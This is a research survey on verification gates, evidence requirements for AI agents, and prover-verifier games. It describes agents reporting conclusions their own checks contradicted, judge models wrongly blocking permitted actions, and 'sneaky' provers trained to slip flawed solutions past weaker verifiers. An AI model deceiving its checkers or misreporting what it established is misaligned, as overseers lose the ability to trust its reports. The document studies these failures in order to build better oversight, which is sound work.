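Conformal filtering deletes claims after the search for evidence has ended. An agent can instead use its tools to look for the missing evidence. In tests on public records, requiring an agent to report only what its checks had established lowered the quality of its reports at first, but a few further checks more than made up for the loss. Those tests relied on exact checks and requirements written in advance, which many questions don't have.

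### Two routes to one conclusion

In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) describe a system for checking records against an organization's requirements. In their main example, a company accepts a software vulnerability report for investigation if the report has a description and either a severity rating with a curator-reviewed advisory or a link to a published security advisory.

Suppose an agent finds the description and the severity rating but no curator review. It may accept the report anyway, even though its checks don't justify doing so. Or it may conclude only that the report has a description, without looking for the link that could still justify acceptance.

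PRIME tries to prevent both mistakes. Before the agent checks anything, the system fixes which combinations of conditions, called routes, justify each conclusion, so nobody can loosen the requirements after a check fails. A program separate from the model runs the checks and records in a ledger whether each condition is true, false or unknown.

The same program acts as a gate. If P(d) is the set of routes to conclusion d and z is the current ledger, the agent may report any conclusion in

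Auth(z) = {c : for some d at least as strong as c, z establishes every condition on a route in P(d)}.

The program also guides the agent. It finds the strongest conclusion the agent could still reach with its remaining tool calls, picks the route that needs the fewest further checks, and shows the agent what is missing. In the example, it directs the agent to the advisory link. While a stronger conclusion is still reachable, the program blocks weaker reports and, up to three times, sends a reminder if the agent tries to stop.

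If the agent stops anyway, an optional feature called completion runs the remaining checks automatically. With or without it, the program reports the strongest conclusion the ledger permits, so an agent that stops early can still produce a useful result.

### The 480-task experiment

Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength, and the agent could make up to 20 tool calls. A report earned 33.3, 66.7 or 100 points for the strongest conclusion in it that the records supported, and 0 if the records supported none of its conclusions. The records supported the strongest conclusion in only 152 tasks and no conclusion in 84, so the highest possible average was 59.2.

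The researchers deliberately made failure common. In 199 tasks they set a requirement the record could not meet, and in 129 they withheld some evidence. The error rates therefore show how agents behave when routes often fail, not how often agents would make unsupported reports in practice.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The informed agent had access to the routes and its own ledger, but no restrictions on what it could report.

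| | Unsupported reports | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no routes or ledger | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Informed agent, no gate | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate alone | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 59.2 |

Giving the agent more information made unsupported reports more common, largely because it reported something far more often (on 99% of answerable tasks instead of 59%). In 67 cases it reported a conclusion even though its ledger listed a failed check on every route to that conclusion, so showing a model the requirements is not enough to make it follow them.

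The 0% follows from the design, since the gate and the scoring used the same routes and the checks were exact. The scores are more informative. With the gate alone, the agent lost the equivalent of 7.9 correct reports of the strongest conclusion per 100 tasks but avoided 26.7 unsupported reports. That trade is worthwhile if the harm from an unsupported report is at least 0.3 times the benefit of a correct report of the strongest conclusion. With guidance, the gated agent scored higher than the ungated one and made no unsupported reports, so there was no trade-off.

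### Why the gate lowered the score

With the gate alone, the agent stopped at the first conclusion it was allowed to report, however many calls it had left. Some search agents trained to abstain also give up too early. The agent without a gate gathered more evidence. If a perfect filter had replaced each of its reports with the strongest conclusion its checks supported, it would have scored 43.5. The gated agent's lower score of 30.1 was therefore mainly due to checks it never made.

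Lucky guesses also helped the ungated agent, because the scoring gave credit for a true conclusion even if the agent had not checked it. Qwen2.5-32B scored 30.3 with no tools and made unsupported reports on 42.1% of tasks. The gate blocks unchecked guesses whether they are right or wrong.

Completion recovered the loss through further checking, adding fewer than one check per task on average and raising the score from 45.5 to 59.2. Guidance alone left much of the gap because the agent often ignored it. The guided agent scored 52.6 when it had only the minimum number of calls needed to reach the strongest conclusion, but with 20 calls it stopped sooner and scored 45.5.

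Ranking the conclusions by strength also mattered. When Khosravi and Huo let the agent report only the strongest conclusion or nothing, it answered 9.8% of answerable tasks and scored 8.1.

A script that ran the checks without a language model also scored 59.2, so an organization that knows which fields to read may not need an agent. The agent was more useful when calls were scarce and each condition could be in any of three fields. It scored 51.5, while a script that tried the fields in order scored 40.3. With twice as many calls, the script reached 58.5 and the agent, which again stopped early, fell to 48.8.

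Khosravi and Huo also adapted five earlier control systems to the same tasks. Three prevented every unsupported report and scored between 38.7 and 52.0. The highest-scoring of the three kept pushing the agent towards the strongest conclusion and used 12.3 model calls per task, compared with PRIME's 5.5. A fourth scored 59.2 by estimating probabilities, but on 11.7% of tasks it reported a conclusion before its checks had established it.

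### Four models

The gate prevented unsupported reports with all four models that the researchers tried, but its effect on the score varied.

| | Unsupported, no gate | Score, no gate | Gate alone | Gate and guidance | With completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.7% | 38.0 | 30.1 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.7% | 30.5 | 26.9 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 19.4% | 35.2 | 29.3 | 36.6 | 59.1 |
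| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 1.0 | 24.7 | 26.1 | not reported |

Qwen2.5-7B rarely made an unsupported report because it rarely reported anything. Without the gate, it gave a conclusion on only 3.8% of answerable tasks. The gate raised its score because PRIME reported what the ledger permitted even when the model did not.

Guidance nearly eliminated the loss for gpt-oss-20b but helped Mistral-Small-24B much less, because that model usually stopped early. Completion removed most of the difference between models by running the missing checks for them. All four models are small by current standards, and a stronger model might stop early less often.

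### When a model judges the evidence

Many requirements depend on what a text means. In another 240 tasks, Qwen2.5-32B had to make judgments about meaning, for example whether a clinical trial's eligibility criteria restricted it to adults. PRIME accepted a judgment only if it came with a verbatim quotation from a text the agent had read, but it could not check whether the judgment was right.

| | Unsupported reports | Average score |
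|---|---|---|
| Informed agent, no gate | 4.2% | 58.5 |
| Gate alone | 1.7% | 47.4 |
| Gate and guidance | 4.6% | 57.5 |
| Gate, guidance and second judgment | 0.8% | 55.1 |

With guidance, the gated agent did no better than the ungated one. About 10% of the judgments in its ledger were wrong, and the gate treated them as established. Guidance led the agent to make more judgments, which raised both its score and its errors. More checking is therefore a less complete remedy when the checks themselves can be wrong.

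For the last row, the same model judged each text again without seeing its first answer, and PRIME recorded the judgment only if the two answers agreed. Unsupported reports fell from 11 to 2, but most of the judgments that this step blocked (46 of 65) were correct. The agent still reported a conclusion on every answerable task, though often a weaker one. By these figures, the second judgment is worthwhile if the harm from an unsupported report is at least about 0.6 times the benefit of a correct report of the strongest conclusion.

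### When the rules are wrong

The requirements can also contain mistakes. Khosravi and Huo had Qwen2.5-32B turn a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results into routes to three conclusions: that a trial must report its results, that the results are due, and that they arrived late. They compared the conclusions with those of an independent tracker that uses the same public registry.

On 600 registrations, the gated and guided agent scored 32.3, with 0.3% unsupported reports. Completion raised the score to 47.7 and unsupported reports to 3.2%, because the extra checks let PRIME reach stronger conclusions, including some that the generated rules wrongly permitted. Completion is still worthwhile here unless the harm of an unsupported report is more than about five times the benefit of a correct report of the strongest conclusion. The informed agent without a gate scored 31.2 and made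 no unsupported reports on these registrations, because it usually stopped at the weakest conclusion, which the scoring always accepted.

When a script applied the same rules to 1,999 registrations, it produced 70 unsupported conclusions. Of these, 55 occurred because the model had left out a rule that a filed certification can extend the deadline.

A second set of rules, written by an AI coding assistant, agreed with the tracker on 98.5% of the registrations it classified. But it classified only 26.3% of all the registrations, partly because it could not read some fields, such as a start date that gave only the month.

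The second set of rules also had trouble with missing records. In an earlier sample of 319 registrations, 80 trials had no results on file. PRIME reported none of them as late, because there was no submission date to check. The tracker treats a missing filing as evidence that nobody filed. An organization that wanted PRIME to do the same would have to write that inference into the rules, and the inference is safe only if the registry is complete.

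### When the gate gives up nothing

Khosravi and Huo prove that under certain conditions the gate loses no supported conclusions. If the agent stops without an accepted report, PRIME with completion still reports the strongest conclusion that the records support, as long as enough calls remain for the checks needed to settle every unknown condition on the routes to that conclusion and to any stronger one.

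The proof relies on exact checks, which never put a false entry in the ledger. The gate therefore never permits anything stronger than c, and at least one route to c stays open. Each automatic check uses one call and reduces N by one, so the calls cannot run out before PRIME establishes c.

PRIME can miss a conclusion even when it has enough calls for the route that needs the fewest calls, because it may first try a stronger conclusion and fail. In one example, the only true route to the middle conclusion takes two checks, but PRIME first uses three checks on a route to the strongest conclusion and finds that one of that route's conditions is false. With four calls it ends at the weakest conclusion, and with five it reaches the middle one.

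A question such as whether a town should close its swimming pool breaks most of the theorem's conditions:

| Condition | With an open-ended question |
|---|---|
| The routes are correct and complete | Nobody can list every combination of evidence that would justify an answer |
| Checks always return the truth | Someone has to judge what the sources mean and how reliable they are |
| The agent knows where to look | It has to search |
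| The relevant evidence is available | Some of it may be unpublished |
| Conclusions form one ranking by strength | Answers can differ in content without one being stronger |
| Enough calls remain | Nobody knows in advance how many checks are needed |

The theorem also assumes that no condition logically depends on another. When some of these assumptions fail, further checking can still help an agent, as it did when the agent had to search three possible fields. But the theorem no longer guarantees that checking will recover everything the gate withholds.

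### Stricter gates on scientific claims

Checking scientific papers is closer to an open-ended task. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a paper's claims against other research and the paper's own derivations, experimental design and code. The system labels a claim as supported only if enough of these checks find sufficient evidence and none finds an unresolved contradiction. Its lenient gate requires one applicable check to succeed, its moderate gate at least two thirds of them, and its strict gate all of them.

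In the paper, coverage is the share of truly supported claims that the system labels as supported, listed in the table below as "sound claims accepted". "Unsound claims accepted" is the share of flawed or questionable claims that get the same label. Codex is a general coding agent with the same instructions and budget.

| | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FactReview, lenient gate | 84.7% | 10.4% |
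| FactReview, moderate gate | 77.6% | 6.8% |
| Codex | 81.7% | 15.3% |

The strict gate lowered both shares further. Across 300 papers, the moderate gate rejected about 286 more sound claims and 110 more unsound ones than the lenient gate. It is therefore worth using over the lenient gate only if accepting an unsound claim does at least 2.6 times as much harm as accepting a sound one does good. But the lenient gate did better than Codex on both measures, so better checking can improve both at once instead of trading one for the other.

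Running the papers' code improved both measures on the 28 papers that had code, although only 8 of them yielded usable results. The share of sound claims accepted rose from 76.8% to 80.0%, or about 22 more claims, and the share of unsound claims accepted fell from 8.0% to 6.5%, or about 8 fewer. The total cost averaged $14.40 for papers with at least one completed experiment, compared with an average of $3.20 in model costs across all papers.

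An extra check can improve one measure and worsen the other. When Yue and colleagues removed the check of experimental design, FactReview accepted more sound claims (80.2%) but also many more unsound ones (12.7%). That check examines what the paper already reports and can add a reason to reject a claim. Running the code can supply new evidence for a claim, which may be why it led FactReview to accept some sound claims that the gate would otherwise have rejected.

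### Gates and unfinished tasks

A gate's effect on an agent depends partly on what happens after the gate blocks something. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested a gate that lets an agent finish only when valid tool results support every required part of its answer. Otherwise, the gate sends the agent back to work with a list of reasons it was blocked.

Liu tested this gate on synthetic data-lookup tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the 66 runs that began with incomplete evidence, the agent never finished prematurely with the gate, compared with 40 times with an ordinary controller. Across all 132 tasks, it completed 97 with full support using the gate and 92 using the controller, but the gate required about 0.9 extra turns and 4,653 extra tokens per task. With a gate that relied on a language model's judgment, the agent completed 64 tasks with full support and finished prematurely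 18 times.

Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, used a similar approach for copying and deleting files across storage sites. A separate program monitored the files directly instead of relying on the agent's report. If the agent had used the wrong identifier, the program supplied the right one and had it try again, and if the storage service was slow, the program waited. With seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5, all 106 tasks run without an artificial fault ended in verified completion. When the researchers deliberately delayed transfers, the tasks that remained unresolved ended as unverified.

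Blocking a wrong action can also help an agent complete its task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied airline agents whose tools would make bookings and cancellations even when company policy forbade them. They added fixed rules that blocked these actions and told the agent why. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with GPT-4o mini, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. Nearly all the improvement with GPT-4o mini came from one rule, which was right every time it blocked a cancellation. Another rule was right only 5% of the time, so each rule should be tested separately.

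In a banking test from *DFAH-Bench* (2026), agents completed fewer tasks when a judge model blocked any action it considered unjustified by the available evidence. A blocked agent got only a generic message and at most two more tries. Agents completed 121 of 260 tasks without a judge, 81 of 263 with one judge model, and 70 of 263 with another.

Many of the refusals had nothing to do with the evidence. With the first judge, 71 runs ended after a third refusal, and in 67 of them every refusal occurred because the record was too long to send to the judge. The second judge also made more mistakes of its own, blocking 40 of 107 permitted actions in a separate test where the first blocked none. The experiment measured the lost work but not how many harmful actions the gates prevented.

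A verification gate can even increase coverage if the agent would otherwise never finish. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) ran a small pilot with Llama 3.1 8B on five questions that each required four linked facts. Without verification, the agent answered none of them. It kept searching until it reached a step limit or the provider cut it off. With simple automatic checks on its answers, it got eight of ten runs right and abstained in the other two. The second run of each question exactly repeated the first, so the result amounts to four correct answers on five questions.

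The checks may not explain the improvement, because the verified agent also had loop controls, including one that blocked identical repeat searches. That control alone might have prevented the endless searching. Adding a planning step to the verified agent reduced its success to one run in ten, partly because an early mistake carried over into later steps.

Afoud and Wu designed the pilot to study answers that are wrong but show no sign of a problem. No such answers occurred, so the pilot could not test whether verification catches them. In informal runs with two larger models, for which they give no figures, agents without verification did finish and answer. Some of those answers were fluent but unsupported. These passed the simple checks, but a judge model rejected them. The gain in coverage may therefore disappear with stronger models, which would need a gate mainly to catch wrong answers.

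## The accuracy cost of checkable solutions in mathematics

In mathematics, a model can supply its own evidence, because a reader with the full solution can check it without looking anything up. Requiring evidence then means requiring solutions that are easy to check. Under this requirement, the model still answers every question but gets fewer right. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of accuracy, called the legibility tax, at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family.

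### A game with an untrustworthy prover

The training method comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). A powerful network, the prover, receives a yes-or-no problem and sends a message to a weaker network, the verifier, which answers yes or no. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct, so the verifier can rely only on what it can check itself.

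In one test, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. Verifiers trained with a cooperative prover were easy to deceive.

If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending nothing useful. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier instead commits first, before it sees the problem, the stable outcomes are exactly those in which some prover can always prove a true "yes" and no prover can prove a false one.

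These two properties are completeness and soundness. Kirchner and colleagues adapted them to problems with many possible answers. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z to problem x ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, let v(x, z) be the verifier's score from 0 to 1, and let h be the prover that is supposed to help. The ideal is

completeness: correct(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x,

soundness: if correct(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0, for every z that a prover of the same kind could write.

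Real models can only approximate this. The definition also depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions

In one of the school problems, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. The task is to find the father's age. A helpful solution gives Shawna's age as 9 and her father's as 45.

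The same large model plays two provers, and an instruction sets its role. The helpful prover's task is to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover's task is to write incorrect solutions that convince it. The verifier is a much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute in the main experiment.

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover by reinforcement learning against that verifier. Both models restart from their original state in every round, and only the verifier's training examples change between rounds. Those examples include the sneaky prover's earlier tricks, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

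OpenAI's research summary *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's tricks changed between rounds. In round 1, it correctly found that Shawna was 9 and then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in round 3 was right, so a reader had to check the solution against the problem to find the error.

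The most successful reward compares a solution's verifier score with the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution above the average earns the difference if its correctness fits the role and loses the difference if it doesn't. Any other solution loses 1 point, whatever its answer. This table uses invented scores that average 1 and, for simplicity, the same four solutions for both roles.

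| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, clearly explained | 3 | +2 | −2 |
| 75, from multiplying by five twice | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 45, badly explained | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 36, from a plain slip in arithmetic | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the model gets no more reward for the correct but badly explained answer of 45 than for the wrong answers. This discourages correct solutions that the verifier finds unconvincing, which may be one reason the model ends up less accurate.

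Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. A helpful solution with a wrong answer got a fixed penalty, and one with the right answer got the verifier's score. Training went worse with this reward. The helpful and sneaky provers kept clearly different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the errors. They did not test this version with people, so it isn't known whether it would have made solutions as legible with less loss of accuracy.

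### How much accuracy the game gave up

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover for correctness alone. It became the most accurate model in the study, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

The researchers then asked 75 people to judge solutions, with 45 seconds for each. The raters saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and gave 15,983 judgments, excluding those from four raters who did no better than chance. As the model's training for correctness continued, the raters judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably. According to OpenAI, the raters made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

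The game avoided this decline. At the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and they were right much more often. But they were right less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two accuracies as 60% and 80%. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the improvement of correctness-only training, which would put the original model at about 40%.

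The gap narrowed over the rounds but did not close. The helpful prover's accuracy rose, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately, so within the game there was no trade-off between accuracy and checkability.

Some of the remaining gap may be due to the experiment's design. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because one model had to play both roles. Kirchner and colleagues also point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible. They didn't compare the two methods at equal legibility, so the 20-point gap between these two models doesn't show how much accuracy is lost in general by making solutions checkable.

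### Is easier checking worth 20 points?

A reader who accepts every answer should prefer the more accurate model. Easier checking helps only if the reader uses it to reject wrong answers.

Suppose a reader misjudges 20% of the solutions from the model trained for correctness and 10% of those from the model trained with the game, in line with the doubling OpenAI reports. Suppose also that the reader is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong solutions.

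| Per 100 problems | Trained for correctness | Trained with the game |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 80 | 60 |
| Right solutions accepted | 64 | 54 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 4 | 4 |

The reader accepts equally many wrong answers from both models but ten more right ones from the model trained for correctness. More generally, let e be the share of that model's solutions that the reader misjudges, and e/2 the share for the game. The reader then accepts 20e wrong answers from either model. The game provides more accepted right answers only if

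60(1 − e/2) > 80(1 − e),

which requires e to be more than 0.4. The reader would have to be little better than a coin toss at judging the less readable solutions.

On school arithmetic, the game was probably not worth the lost accuracy for an ordinary user. The case for it is stronger on problems so hard that people can barely judge a solution unless the model has made it easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues had these problems in mind, since they propose the game as a way to supervise models more capable than people. But they tested it on only one set of easy problems, and the training requires problems with known answers.

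### Verifiers that are too small or too large

Training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Within that range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, Kirchner and colleagues could not train a new sneaky prover to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, at least within 8,000 training steps. Some attacks still worked against verifiers with a thousandth of the compute until round 4.

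When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. On a problem about Shawna's father, one such prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations", switched from years to dollars and answered 385. A verifier that can't follow simple arithmetic may reward text that only sounds like mathematics.

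When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A capable verifier may also need less explanation than a person does, so training gives the prover less incentive to explain.

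The evidence for these two extremes is weaker than for the main result. The researchers did not tune the training thoroughly for every size, so better settings might have helped. The human judgments for the equal-sized verifier come from a pilot study with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month and may have improved with practice or grown tired.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

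Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method overstated the loss of accuracy, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and having a second model turn its working into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tested this idea in February 2026.

They first train a solver for correctness alone and then leave it unchanged. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working. The translator plays the game against a verifier. In its faithful role it keeps the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role it argues for a wrong one.

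The formal change is to remove correctness from completeness. In the original game, the helpful prover had to be right on every problem. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translation when it is right:

completeness: if correct(x, τ(s(x))) = 1, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1,

faithfulness: τ(s(x)) has the same final answer as s(x).

Soundness stays the same. When the verifier commits first, the stable outcomes are provably exactly those that satisfy all three conditions. A solver that gets 57% of problems right can satisfy them, whereas the original definition would require 100%.

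Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, as solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school problems.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Ordinary game | 22.3% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |

The translated solutions lost about one right answer in the whole test. The ordinary game raised accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, which is 27% of the 47.4 points gained by correctness-only training. In OpenAI's experiment, the share was half.

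### Same answer, missing step

The translated solutions kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy, as expected, because the translator was given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. As with citations that a model adds after writing, the method preserves the answer almost by design. Its value depends on whether the translation makes the answer easier to check, which Kim and Lee did not test with people.

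The translations generally became shorter and better organized over eight rounds. The sneaky translator also needed more training to fool the verifier in round 2 than in round 1, so the verifier had become more robust, but that doesn't show that people can check the solutions.

One of the paper's own examples gives reason for doubt. Readers borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver wrote 3 × 42 = 126, then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translation included the 42, the calculation of 126 and "Answer: 168", but not the addition. The sneaky translation had the same two steps but gave 126 as the answer.

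The missing addition separates the right solution from the wrong one. A hurried reader might even prefer the wrong one, because its answer matches its last line of working. This is only one example, but neither the faithfulness condition nor the accuracy table would reveal the problem, because both depend only on the final answer.

Research mathematics has a similar problem. *Danus* (Liu, Gao et al., 2026) describes a system whose agents prove many small statements and have a verifier check each one. When another agent turns these into a readable paper, it shortens steps and links statements that almost fit together, so the resulting proof can be wrong even if each statement is correct. The system therefore sends the finished paper through the verifier again. A translator for school problems could have its reasoning checked in the same way, but this would add another verification step and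 might lead the system to reject some answers.

The translator also has to preserve the solver's wrong answers, which were 43% of the total. In the formal game, it earns more for making them more convincing. In training, Kim and Lee changed this so that a wrong answer with an above-average verifier score loses points. But a translation with a below-average score loses 2 points, more than an above-average one can lose with the four attempts per problem that they used. The translator therefore gains nothing by making the solver's error easy to see.

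### Was the ordinary game a fair comparison?

A well-designed version of the ordinary game would probably lose less accuracy than the 22.3% figure implies. The translator could build on work the solver had already done, but the ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its solution for the verifier. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of space could have been another main cause of the prover's low accuracy.

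A fairer test would let the ordinary prover reason privately first and show the verifier only the final solution. If that recovered most of the lost 34.7 points, a separate translator would be unnecessary. Many current models already reason before they answer, so they may lose less accuracy than Llama-2 did, though neither study tested this.

The ordinary game also differed from OpenAI's in its models, prompts and training methods. Kim and Lee gave the sneaky prover the right answer to speed up training. They stopped the ordinary game after round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's verifier score. The translator trained for eight rounds.

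The verifier may also have been too strong. It had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover, whereas OpenAI's successful verifiers had at most a sixtieth of the prover's compute. Parameters and compute are not equivalent measures, but the comparison suggests a much smaller gap in ability than in OpenAI's original game. Kim and Lee briefly tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters and saw little improvement in readability.

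### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either game on a strong model from 2025 or 2026, but some related work suggests that accuracy and readability still don't always improve together.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They gave a much weaker model longer and longer openings of each piece and checked each time whether it could finish the problem. A model scored well if its reasoning helped the weaker one early and throughout.

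More accurate models tended to help weaker models slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came 11th for helping. Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for helping, so high accuracy doesn't rule out useful explanations. The study doesn't measure the legibility tax, because it compares different models rather than one model trained in two ways, and because it examines working notes that developers did not necessarily intend for readers.

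A model rewarded for proofs that pass a check can still perform very well. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed, and trained a verifier to predict those scores. They then rewarded a proof-writing model mainly for the scores the verifier gave its proofs. With many attempts and repeated checking, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

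Their verifier was as capable as the prover, but unlike the equal-sized verifier in OpenAI's game, it kept improving. It learned from scores for the reasoning instead of only the final answer, and another model checked whether the errors it reported were real. The researchers also kept retraining it on new proofs that were hard to judge. But they did not test whether people or weaker models could easily check the proofs, or train a comparison model without the verifier's reward. Rewarding only final answers would not have been a real alternative, because a proof is correct only if its reasoning is sound.

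Another approach withholds answers that the model can't defend, without changing the model's accuracy. In OpenAI's game, the verifier reads one solution and cannot ask questions about it. This format comes from Anil and colleagues, and *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) criticizes it for its limited formal strength. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) instead let the verifier question the prover for several turns, without training either model. They counted an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

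The test used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of the answers counted as reliable, and 84.2% of those were right. With GPT-5.4 as prover and GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, only 43% counted as reliable, but 97.6% of those were right.

Withholding the other answers would reduce coverage. At the published rates, it would remove about 36 right answers and about 21 wrong ones per 100 questions for the GPT models. This is worthwhile if k, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one, exceeds 1.7. For the Claude models, the break-even value is about 1.2.

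This method also needs a verifier strong enough for the questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, the answers that weaker pairs of models accepted were sometimes only as accurate as the ones they rejected, or less accurate.

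## Prover-verifier training on retrieved documents, compared with mathematics

The mathematical games train a prover to write solutions that a verifier can check. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game to train a better verifier, a model that answers from retrieved documents and refuses when they are insufficient. This training hardly changed accuracy on ordinary text, whereas the mathematical game lowered accuracy by 20 points. The two results measure different things, so they don't show that requiring evidence lowers accuracy less than requiring checkable solutions does.

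### Three versions of each text

The researchers, most of them at the German company Aleph Alpha, call the model in training Arthur. For each question, Arthur answers from three versions of the same text, without being told which one it has: the original, one that Merlin has partly hidden to help, and one that Morgana has partly hidden to mislead.

Merlin and Morgana are two ways of using one procedure, not separate models. Software hides each sentence in turn, by blocking the model's attention to it, and records how probable the right answer, a refusal and a wrong answer become. Merlin then hides the 60% of sentences whose removal leaves the right answer most probable, while Morgana hides the 60% whose removal makes a wrong answer most probable. The software does this with the current model throughout training, so Morgana keeps targeting the mistakes the model still makes.

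Suppose the question is what an adult swim costs, and the pool's price list gives £6 for adults and £3 for children. Merlin keeps the adult price and hides most of the rest. Morgana hides the adult price and leaves the children's price. Arthur should answer £6 when given Merlin's version and refuse to answer when given Morgana's.

Training reduces a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = 0.25 L_original + 0.5 L_Merlin + 0.25 L_Morgana.

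The loss terms L_original and L_Merlin penalize any output other than the expected answer. L_Morgana penalizes wrong answers but not refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning, the main comparison, uses only L_original.

Refusal has to count as correct against Morgana because she may have removed the evidence. If only the right answer counted as correct, Arthur would have to guess or rely on memory. Always refusing doesn't work either, because Arthur is expected to answer when given Merlin's version. The method also creates its own unanswerable examples, which removes the need to collect or label them as Trust-Align did.

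If the right answer counts as a success, a model that has memorized the price gets full credit without any evidence. *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later web article by Parcalabescu, one of the paper's authors, prevents this by counting only a refusal as success against Morgana.

Putting more weight on Morgana discourages Arthur from giving unsupported answers but may lead it to refuse questions it could have answered. According to Parcalabescu, the method can't determine the right weights, because they depend on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a missing one.

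### What the information bound guarantees

Merlin and Morgana also provide a test of whether the model uses its documents. Let ε_c be the rate at which Arthur fails to give the right answer from Merlin's text, and ε_s the rate at which it gives a wrong answer from Morgana's. Deiseroth and colleagues calculate

Q = 1 − ε_c − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s),

which is a lower limit on how reliably the visible parts of Merlin's text indicate the right outcome. For two equally likely outcomes, those parts then carry at least

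I = 1 − H(Q), where H(Q) = −Q log₂ Q − (1 − Q) log₂(1 − Q),

bits of information about the outcome. One bit would settle the matter completely. To apply this to open-ended answers, the researchers score every answer as simply right or wrong. If both error rates are 10%, Q is 0.8 and the guarantee is 0.28 bits. At 15%, the guarantee falls to 0.12 bits, so even moderate error rates use up most of it.

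The theory comes from *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), whose full formula has more terms. One weakens the guarantee if a few texts contain many of the cues Merlin relies on but don't justify the same answers. Deiseroth and colleagues leave this term out, arguing that such patterns are negligible in ordinary question answering.

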